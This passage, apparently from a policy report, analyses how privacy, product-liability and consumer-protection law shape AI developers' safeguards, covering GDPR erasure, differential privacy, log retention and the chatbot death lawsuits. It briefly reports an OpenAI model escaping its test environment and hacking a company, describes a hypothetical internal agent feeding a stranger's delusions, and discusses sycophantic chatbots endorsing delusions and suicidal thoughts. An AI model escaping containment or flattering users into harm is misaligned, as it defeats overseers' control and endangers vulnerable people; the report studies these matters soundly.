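Probably few developers could prove that a large model trained on the open web is anonymous, because researchers have extracted so much text from such models. Without that proof, a developer needs a legal basis for using the data, and usually relies on "legitimate interests". It must show that it has a lawful purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Safeguards can help with the last requirement. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, letting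 people opt out before training, and letting them report memorized data so that the developer can try to make the model unlearn it. This balancing test may affect more engineering decisions than the anonymity test does.

### Erasure, correction and false statements

The GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company has used it unlawfully, and the right to have inaccurate data corrected (rectification). Both rights are fairly simple to honor in a customer database, where staff can find a person's record and delete or edit it, but a language model has no such record.

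OpenAI told four Canadian privacy regulators that making a trained model forget specific personal information was not currently feasible (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). When someone asks it to delete their details, the company instead adds them to a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's responses, and filters them out of future training runs. It does this only after verifying that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. The blocklist leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires the company to keep the details it was asked to delete.

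False statements are harder to handle, because blocking a wrong answer does not produce a correct one. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in 2024 over ChatGPT's wrong answers about a public figure's date of birth. In 2025 it filed another for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and number of children. Noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

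OpenAI now uses web search to handle some correction requests, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. When a user asks about the person who requested the correction, the system prompts the model to look up current information and use it in the answer. This is a sensible remedy if the harm comes from what users read, but it is incomplete if the law also requires the information stored in the model's weights to be accurate. It also does not help when there is no reliable information about the person online.

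### Enforcement in Italy and Canada

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, after a bug exposed the titles of some users' conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged that the company had trained on personal data without a valid legal basis, had failed to inform people properly, had not reported the breach and lacked age checks. The regulator also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

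A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. As PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains, the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have handed over its unfinished case, as other national regulators had done. So nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful, and that question now falls in principle to Ireland's regulator.

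The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as one fine and "zero survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, but the record is thin even with it included. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so the potential penalty, *D*, is very large. But the chance of a successful claim, *q*, looks small. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Most of those cases had nothing to do with AI, and a famous chatbot attracts more attention than a typical company, so the chance of a fine is probably higher for a leading developer.

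The Canadian investigation produced more visible changes without a fine. In May 2026 the four regulators found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had not adequately documented consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that it had failed to obtain valid consent and had not met their accuracy requirements. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not tested the general accuracy of their output about individuals.

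OpenAI disputed most of the findings, but during the investigation it built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers in training data. It also introduced tests of factual accuracy and schedules for deleting data, and it had retired both models under investigation. The federal regulator considered the case conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their statutes require consent that OpenAI could not obtain for scraped data. Quebec left its findings on consent and retention unresolved.

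These measures are closer to what privacy law aims for than a fine would be, but they are hard to verify. OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality, according to the full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The regulators relied mainly on the company's written answers and interviews with employees. The timing doesn't prove that the investigation caused the changes, since OpenAI was facing complaints in several countries and had commercial reasons to replace its older models.

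### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model built on unlawfully obtained data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to obtain such orders, mostly through settlements. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' photos. The agency had accused it of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping the photos of customers who had closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. A 2023 order also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms derived from its face-recognition images.

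The reasoning is that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to use. Deleting only the data, as in the Anthropic copyright settlement, lets the company keep the most valuable thing it made from the data.

A deletion order can cost a developer as much as rebuilding the model, plus the sales lost in the meantime. If a model cost $100 million to train, a 1% chance of losing it adds $1 million to expected liability. Developers therefore have a reason to check data before training and to record which data went into which model, so that a violation in one dataset does not endanger every product.

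The threat of deletion is less credible for the largest models. Everalbum's models depended on the photos at issue, whereas a disputed dataset might make up a tiny fraction of a language model's training text. The EDPB says European regulators can also order a developer to delete a model, but only if that is proportionate, and they may consider whether retraining would be enough. A regulator would hesitate to shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users over a small share of its data. A developer ordered to delete an open-weight model also can't retrieve the copies other people have already downloaded.

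### Differential privacy

Simulated attacks can show that known methods fail to extract someone's data, but not that every future method will. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, whatever method an attacker uses. A training process *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes *S*,

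Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of an outcome. The limit is a factor of *e*^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε is 2. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails.

Suppose a model is asked for a particular person's ten-digit phone number. A random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If a model trained without the person's record does no better, adding the record can raise the probability of a correct answer to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ. The guarantee also limits membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, someone who starts out 50% sure that a record was included could become at most 88% sure, because the odds can rise from 1:1 to no more than 7.4:1.

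Google trained an open-weight model, VaultGemma, with this guarantee from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in ten billion. During training, the algorithm calculates how each sequence of text would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the changes from a large batch of sequences and adds random noise to hide the effect of any single sequence. The noise interferes less with learning when batches are larger, so Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch.

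The researchers gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. But the test counted only continuations that matched the original, exactly or nearly, for 50 tokens, so it alone provides little evidence about whether the model memorized phone numbers. The mathematical guarantee is better evidence on that question.

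The guarantee still has a gap, because it covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than the people the law protects. If someone's number appears in seven sequences, the general limit loosens from *e*² to *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and a person's details may also appear in many documents. Removing duplicates therefore makes differential privacy more useful.

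Private training lowers a model's quality substantially. *VaultGemma* compares its model's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and 6.0% for the much older GPT-2. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from that model's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's. Private fine-tuning also lowers quality. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's score for sorting news articles by topic fell from 90% to 77% at an ε of 8. At an ε of 3, a much stronger guarantee, the score was 75%, so loosening ε from 3 to 8 would regain little quality in that setting.

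Differential privacy may also make it harder to meet the law's accuracy requirements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of claims were correct for VaultGemma, the differentially private model, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 2, which used the same training data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%. VaultGemma often made up false facts where it had failed to learn the true ones.

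According to the researchers, this happens because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts. At an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn a fact even when the fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. These were small models without the post-training that might teach them to answer "I don't know", and the articles were not mainly about people. The results still suggest that a safeguard against revealing facts about someone could lead a model to make more false claims about that person.

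A developer competing on quality has little reason to train its main model with differential privacy, especially while European regulators rarely collect fines. Masking names and numbers before training offers no comparable guarantee, but it costs much less. Differential privacy makes more sense for fine-tuning on a hospital's records, where the data is sensitive and the model can learn general knowledge from other data, if users can tolerate the loss of accuracy.

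### Deleting logs and investigating misuse

The GDPR also requires data minimisation (using only the personal data needed for a purpose) and storage limitation (keeping it no longer than necessary). Safety teams often want to keep more data. If police discover in October that someone used a chatbot to plan a crime in June, investigators need the June conversations. Analysts may also have to compare weeks of activity to find a campaign spread across many accounts.

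A court order in a copyright case can prevent an AI company from deleting conversations as promised. OpenAI normally deleted them within 30 days of a user's request. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs wanted to search it for copies of their articles. The order covered free and most paid ChatGPT accounts, as well as business customers using OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. It did not affect API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data. OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR, but the court refused to lift it.

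OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the agreement ending this duty still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving output from certain accounts. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

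The dispute affects a safety team's decision about whether to keep logs, even though it wasn't about misuse. A court can stop a company from deleting a log it already has, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand to see it. A company that never creates the log avoids both problems, but it has nothing to examine when something goes wrong.

Privacy law leaves developers options between keeping everything and keeping nothing. The EDPB lists fraud detection and better threat detection among the interests that can justify using personal data. The developer must still show that it needs the data and has limited the intrusion, which it can do in several ways.

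Companies can keep some conversations longer than others. Anthropic's published policy in 2025, for example, allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them for violating its rules, much longer than ordinary deleted conversations. This works well for known kinds of misuse, but if a classifier fails to recognise a new kind, the company deletes the evidence on the normal schedule.

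Companies can also restrict access to logs by storing them separately, letting only a few investigators open them and recording each time someone does. These measures protect users from curious employees and reduce the damage from a stolen password, but they do not stop a court from demanding the logs.

A third approach is to monitor usage without having people read individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, group similar ones and show analysts descriptions of groups that include enough different users. It can reveal a coordinated campaign that no single conversation would expose. But investigating a serious incident usually requires the original conversation, so a developer would still have to keep some logs for a limited time.

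The conflict is much smaller for agents that a developer runs on its own network. Their logs are mainly commands, file changes and network requests. They may contain information about employees, or about customers if an agent works with customer data, but the developer can mask much of that and still see whether an agent tried to leave its test environment. Minimisation is therefore a weak excuse for not monitoring internal agents, though privacy law gives developers little reason to monitor them.

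### Privacy law and the five safeguards

| Safeguard | Reason to buy it under privacy law |
|---|---|
| Filter for near-verbatim text | Weak, because personal details are often too short for it to catch. A blocklist of names and numbers is more useful, but only while the developer controls access to the model. |
| Removal of duplicated training data | Moderate. It reduces memorization and strengthens differential privacy, but a detail that appears once can still be sensitive. |
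| Age checks with crisis routing | Mixed. The Garante faulted OpenAI for lacking age checks, but checking ages and detecting a crisis both require more personal data. |
| Hazard evaluations before release | Strong for tests of extraction, membership inference and accuracy about people. None for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon or will deceive its users. |
| Monitoring of internally deployed agents | Weak. Monitoring can help protect personal data from an agent that misuses its access, but the law also limits what the logs may contain and how long the developer keeps them. |

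## Product liability: safer design, warnings and the limits of the word "product"

Product liability gives developers a reason to control how their products interact with people, whereas copyright and privacy law give them reasons to control what their models remember. A person injured by a defective product can sue the company that sold it, and often other companies in the supply chain, without a contract with any of them. Families who blame chatbots for deaths and mental breakdowns have made this doctrine central to their lawsuits. It encourages developers to build safety features that a jury can see in the finished product, but gives them little reason to monitor a model they never sell.

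### Three kinds of defect

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes product liability as a series of responses to new technology. The spread of cars led courts to let injured drivers sue the manufacturer as well as the dealer. Mass production later led them to impose strict liability, so that injured customers did not have to prove carelessness in a factory they had never seen. The law now recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

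A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own plan. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all reasonable care. Such claims will probably be rare for AI, because copies of software are normally identical. A corrupted copy of a model's weights might count as a manufacturing defect, though.

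A design defect is a flaw in the plan for a product, so every copy has it. If a chatbot encourages delusions because of how its developer trained it, the model is working as built, and the plaintiff has to argue that the developer should have built it differently.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the seller should have warned people about a risk that was not obvious. Most courts ask whether the seller acted reasonably. The plaintiff must also prove that a warning would have made a difference, which is hard because nobody knows how a person would have reacted to a warning she never received. Ramakrishnan notes that many judges ease this burden by presuming that people heed warnings.

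Warnings appeal to developers because they cost almost nothing and leave the model unchanged, but they do little to protect a user who trusts the chatbot more than the warning. As Sharkey points out, a seller that learns of a substantial risk after the sale may also have to warn existing customers, so a developer can't stop looking for risks once it has released a model.

### Two tests for a dangerous design

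SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* summarises the two tests for a design defect in California, where plaintiffs have filed many of the chatbot cases. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works well for blatant failures, such as a homework assistant encouraging a teenager's delusions, which few people would expect.

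The test works less well when users have no settled expectations, or when the victim isn't a user. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which someone turned fertiliser into a weapon. A federal appeals court rejected a victim's claim against the manufacturer because she could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same logic, a chatbot that helps an attacker might meet its ordinary users' expectations, and the attacker's victims would then have no claim under this test.

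The risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, compares a design's dangers with its advantages. Under California's model jury instruction, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors are told to consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer alternative design was feasible when the product was made, and what the alternative's cost and other disadvantages would have been.

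Other states can be harder on plaintiffs. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey says that few courts have adopted this version in full, although most now use some form of risk-utility test for design. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a plaintiff who bears the burden of proof loses on this issue, whereas a plaintiff in California wins.

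### Applying risk-utility to a sycophantic chatbot

A sycophantic model tends to agree with its users and flatter them, even when they are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sycophantic chatbot has 10 million users and contributes to 40 serious injuries a year, with an average harm of $2 million and a total of $80 million. The developer could retrain the model and rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) so that it challenges false beliefs more often. This would cut the injuries to 15 a year and the total harm to $30 million.

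The safer design therefore prevents $50 million of harm a year. Training and testing it costs $5 million a year, and some users find it colder and less helpful. If the average user would pay $2 a year to keep the old model, the change costs users $20 million a year. The total cost is $25 million, half of the benefit, so a jury that accepted these figures should find the old design defective.

The result depends heavily on the value of what users lose. If that loss is $6 per user, the change costs $65 million in total, and the old design passes. The break-even point is $4.50 per user. A plaintiff would argue that enjoying flattery is not much of a benefit, while the developer would point to lonely users who feel better after a warm conversation. The developer probably can't count its own lost profits, since under the Restatement lower corporate earnings are not a factor in judging a design.

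Causation is also uncertain, because some users would have suffered a breakdown whichever chatbot they used. If the sycophantic design caused only half of the injuries that the safer design seems to prevent, the benefit falls to $25 million, which equals the cost. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which in California is the developer.

Jurors don't have to do this arithmetic, and most will probably reason more loosely. But a developer can do it before release, and it shows that an expert witness on either side would benefit from measurements of how often the model endorses delusions and how much users lose when it stops doing so.

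### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The first major test was the Florida case over a teenager's death. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company's Character A.I. app lets users talk to chatbots that imitate fictional and real people. In her *Order* (2025), issued on 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She held that the app was a product where those claims arose from defects in the app itself, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

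Conway had to reconcile two lines of cases. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, as when a mother blamed a violent video game for inspiring her son's killer. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after an injured plaintiff alleged that its design had distracted a driver. That plaintiff objected to how the app worked, not to any idea it expressed.

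Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said to her son, including sexual remarks, and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed her son, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

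This distinction is hard to apply to a language model because its design shows mostly in the words it produces. The human mannerisms in Garcia's complaint included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are part of the chatbots' text, yet the order treats them as design. Similarly, sycophancy appears only in what the model writes, but it results from training and instructions and affects millions of conversations. On Conway's reasoning, a complaint about that general tendency looks like a design claim, while a complaint about one opinion the chatbot expressed looks like a claim about ideas.

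The order also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google contributed technology to the underlying model and was substantially involved in integrating it into the app. If other courts accept this theory, a developer that supplies models to app companies may have to consider the apps' safety features as well as its own.

Because Conway was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, she did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death. She also declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was protected speech. The January 2026 settlement left all three questions unanswered.

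Commentators disagree about what the court decided. Ramakrishnan writes that it held such chatbots to be products, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The order is narrower than Ramakrishnan's description and firmer than Mondaq's. It is a single trial judge's decision, so other courts are free to disagree with it.

### Product or service?

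Product liability traditionally does not cover services, so a patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove carelessness. Software is like a product in that a company makes it once and distributes it widely, but the company also keeps operating it and each customer has a different experience, as with a service.

California courts have disagreed over whether social media platforms are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, according to SCOCAblog, the judge ruled that they were not, partly because they are intangible and people use them in different ways. The product claims never reached the jury, but in March 2026 it still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. In *Neville v. Snap*, another California judge let product claims over Snapchat continue and called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". A federal court in California examined each feature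 separately and asked whether it was comparable to a tangible product.

Sharkey would instead have courts ask whether a system is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. Under this test, ChatGPT is a product because every customer gets an equivalent starting model. An agent that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service. The test fits the reasons for strict liability better than asking whether someone can touch the software. It also gives developers less reason to call something a service merely to escape liability. Its weakness is that many business systems combine a mass-produced model with custom instructions and tools, and a court would have to decide which of them caused the injury.

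### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The same question is central to a growing group of suits against OpenAI. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after his suicide. They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. In its answer to the complaint, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI also said that the model had passed thorough testing, including tests on users' mental health. No court has decided which account is right.

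In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from different California courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle issues that the cases share. The official title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

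The plaintiffs' motion described eight of the cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Age checks could therefore have made little difference in most of them. The adults' cases depend more on how ChatGPT responds to any user who is in crisis or losing touch with reality.

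The group included about two dozen suits in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected it to reach 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a defectively designed product. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on this yet.

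Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate claims that ChatGPT contributed to his death. A separate state case concerns its alleged role in his mother's death. The federal court may rule first, but the state case may show how well the tests for defective design protect people who were not using the product.

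Plaintiffs are not relying on the word "product" alone. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April for an anonymous woman, combines strict liability for defective design and failure to warn with several negligence claims. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, those negligence claims can continue, as they did in *K.G.M.*

### Safeguards as alternative designs

A safeguard helps a plaintiff when she can present it as a feasible design that the developer rejected. Age checks are the easiest to present this way because other companies already use them and a jury can understand them without learning how a language model works. They also fit the distinction in *Garcia*. In Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argues that such measures would not change how the company offered its alleged speech. However, age checks reduce privacy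 and wrongly exclude some adults.

Plaintiffs have cited developers' copyright safeguards as evidence that crisis routing is feasible. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. A filter that helps a developer defend against copyright claims can therefore weaken its defense in a product liability case.

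The comparison is imperfect, because recognising a crisis requires more judgement than matching a passage against an index of books. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million users are in crisis in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 9,000 people in crisis and flag 99,900 others, or about 11 false alarms for each correct one. Those false alarms are tolerable if the chatbot only offers a helpline number, but they are a much greater disadvantage if it ends the conversation or contacts the police. A plaintiff therefore has a stronger case if she proposes a graduated response that reserves those actions for clear signs of crisis.

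Session limits are technically simple, and the federal social media court treated the lack of screen-time limits as a possible basis for a product claim. But chatbots have more legitimate uses that take hours than video feeds do, and a fixed limit could cut off a distressed person at a bad moment. Break reminders, or limits only for minors, would be easier to defend as better designs.

Reducing sycophancy could help users of any age, but it is harder to prove feasible. The plaintiff needs evidence that the developer could have made the model less agreeable at the time without ruining it. An earlier version, a competitor's model or an internal experiment might provide that evidence. Rewriting the system prompt takes little work, whereas retraining can change the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Of the four measures, this is the closest to alignment work, since it changes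 the model's tendencies rather than just restricting who uses it or for how long.

### Models that nobody sells

Even if every court decided that AI models were products, a developer could still harm people in ways that product liability does not reach. The doctrine covers injuries from products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan describes several kinds of case that it would therefore miss:

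- Stolen weights. An employee steals a poorly protected model and uses it to kill people. The developer has not distributed anything.
- Private access. A developer gives a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and someone there misuses it. This is not a commercial distribution either.
- Some open-weight releases. If a company publishes weights to promote its other products, a court might call that commercial distribution. If it has no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply.
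- Internal deployment. A developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on public message boards. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The developer has sold access to other chatbots, but not to the one that did the damage.

The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 also belongs in the last group. No one, including the company it hacked, had bought a defective product. Negligence can cover all of these situations, because people generally owe others a duty of reasonable care whether or not they sell anything.

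Courts could stretch the meaning of distribution, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If a non-commercial open-weight release counted, a hobbyist who built a free app on the model might also be liable for its defects. Judges could exempt hobbyists, but each such exception would make the law less predictable. This is a good reason to leave these cases to negligence, but doing so means that product liability gives developers almost no reason to secure their weights or monitor their internal agents.

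### Judging a design or judging a developer

Ramakrishnan's other criticism applies even when the developer has sold the model. Jurors given the risk-benefit instruction consider "the [product]'s design" and possible alternatives to it. Under California's negligence instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation, so they can consider directly how the company tested and monitored its model and whether it should have released it.

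Asking whether a company could have used an alternative design makes sense for a system prompt that tells a chatbot to please its users, because an engineer wrote the prompt and could have written another. The question makes less sense for a dangerous tendency that nobody chose, since developers don't write a model's weights and testing shows only some of the model's behavior. If a company missed such a tendency because it tested too little, asking jurors about "an alternative design" is an indirect way of asking whether the company should have tested more.

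Product liability fits monitoring even less well. Suppose software flags suspicious accounts and employees review them. If an overworked reviewer misses an obvious attack, the model may have no design defect. If a separate AI system does the reviewing, the court may have to decide whether that system is part of the product. Ramakrishnan objects that liability should not depend on such technical details, and that a court applying negligence law could simply ask whether the company took reasonable care.

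Sharkey argues that a plaintiff can use developers' choices, including how they clean training data and test models, to support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but replies that the design question distorts the importance of those choices. Sharkey also notes that courts have imposed a duty to test on makers of medical products, since nobody can weigh a design's risks and benefits without knowing what they are.

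Sharkey's reply works well when better testing would have led to a safer model. The plaintiff can show jurors the model the company would have built, without reconstructing every decision inside the company. This is an advantage because outsiders know little about how AI companies work. The reply does not help much with human monitoring, or when a developer gives a useful model to a customer who is obviously unfit to use it, because there may be no better design to point to.

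Plaintiffs can reduce the problem by also suing for negligence, but the two claims may interfere with each other. In a California appeal that Ramakrishnan cites, the court held that General Motors could not have designed a car negligently if the car's design was not defective. Jurors who are satisfied with a chatbot's design might therefore pay less attention to evidence of careless testing.

### Europe's new directive and the AI LEAD Act

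The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats AI systems as products, even when people use them over the internet. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale remain under the old rules, but a substantial later modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. This wording protects bystanders better than a test based on what the buyer expects. The directive also makes a manufacturer responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This rule suits a chatbot whose developer changes it every few weeks.

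A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that the claimant suffered.
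- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, the claimant may need to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

American plaintiffs already have broad rights to demand documents, so the directive's presumptions give European plaintiffs a bigger advantage over American ones than its disclosure rules do. Suppose a European family shows that a chatbot probably encouraged a relative's delusions but can't explain how its training led to this. A court could presume the defect, and the developer would need evidence to rebut it. A developer that had run no tests would have little to show the judge, even though the directive doesn't directly punish it for not testing.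 The directive therefore gives developers a stronger reason than American product liability does to test their models and keep the results.

The directive has gaps of its own. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and some lost data, so a business whose systems an AI agent hacks can't use it. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. It may cover more internal deployment than American law does, because it applies to products that a company puts into service in Europe without selling them first. No court has yet decided whether this includes a developer's private use of its own model, and the victim would still have to be an individual who suffered a covered harm.

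In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Congress has not passed the bill, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. For now, whether an AI system counts as a product depends on the state and sometimes on the judge.

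### Product liability and the five safeguards

| Safeguard | Reason to buy it under product liability |
|---|---|
| Filter for near-verbatim text | None, since copied text rarely injures anyone. Plaintiffs may even cite the filter as proof that the developer could have blocked dangerous content. |
| Removal of duplicated training data | None. |
| Age checks with crisis routing | Strong. Both are visible features of the finished product, and plaintiffs can present them as feasible alternatives. Crisis routing also protects adults. |
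| Hazard evaluations before release | Moderate in the United States. They help a developer find and defend a safer design, but jurors judge the design more than the testing. Stronger in the European Union, where test results can help rebut a presumption of defect. |
| Monitoring of internally deployed agents | Almost none in the United States, because the developer has not sold or distributed the agent. Uncertain in the European Union. |

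## Consumer protection: honest claims, disclosures and protection of minors

Consumer protection law governs how companies inform and treat their customers, so a court can apply it to a chatbot without first deciding whether the chatbot is a product. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Every state has a similar statute. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, stresses that no law exempts AI. Regulators can use these statutes to enforce safety promises that mostly don't matter under the other doctrines, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

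### Deception and unfairness

A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead people who act reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. If an advertisement targets teenagers, the agency considers how a reasonable teenager would understand it.

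A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertises that its chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests but has never measured this, the claim is deceptive even if the number later turns out to be right.

Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair, whatever the company said about it, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The last condition resembles the risk-utility test for a defective design. The sycophantic chatbot in the previous section could meet all three conditions. For example, users can't easily avoid a tendency they don't notice.

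State definitions of an unfair practice vary. Florida's courts also call a practice unfair if it offends public policy and is unethical or oppressive, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. This definition gives judges more discretion than the federal test does and leaves developers less sure what to build.

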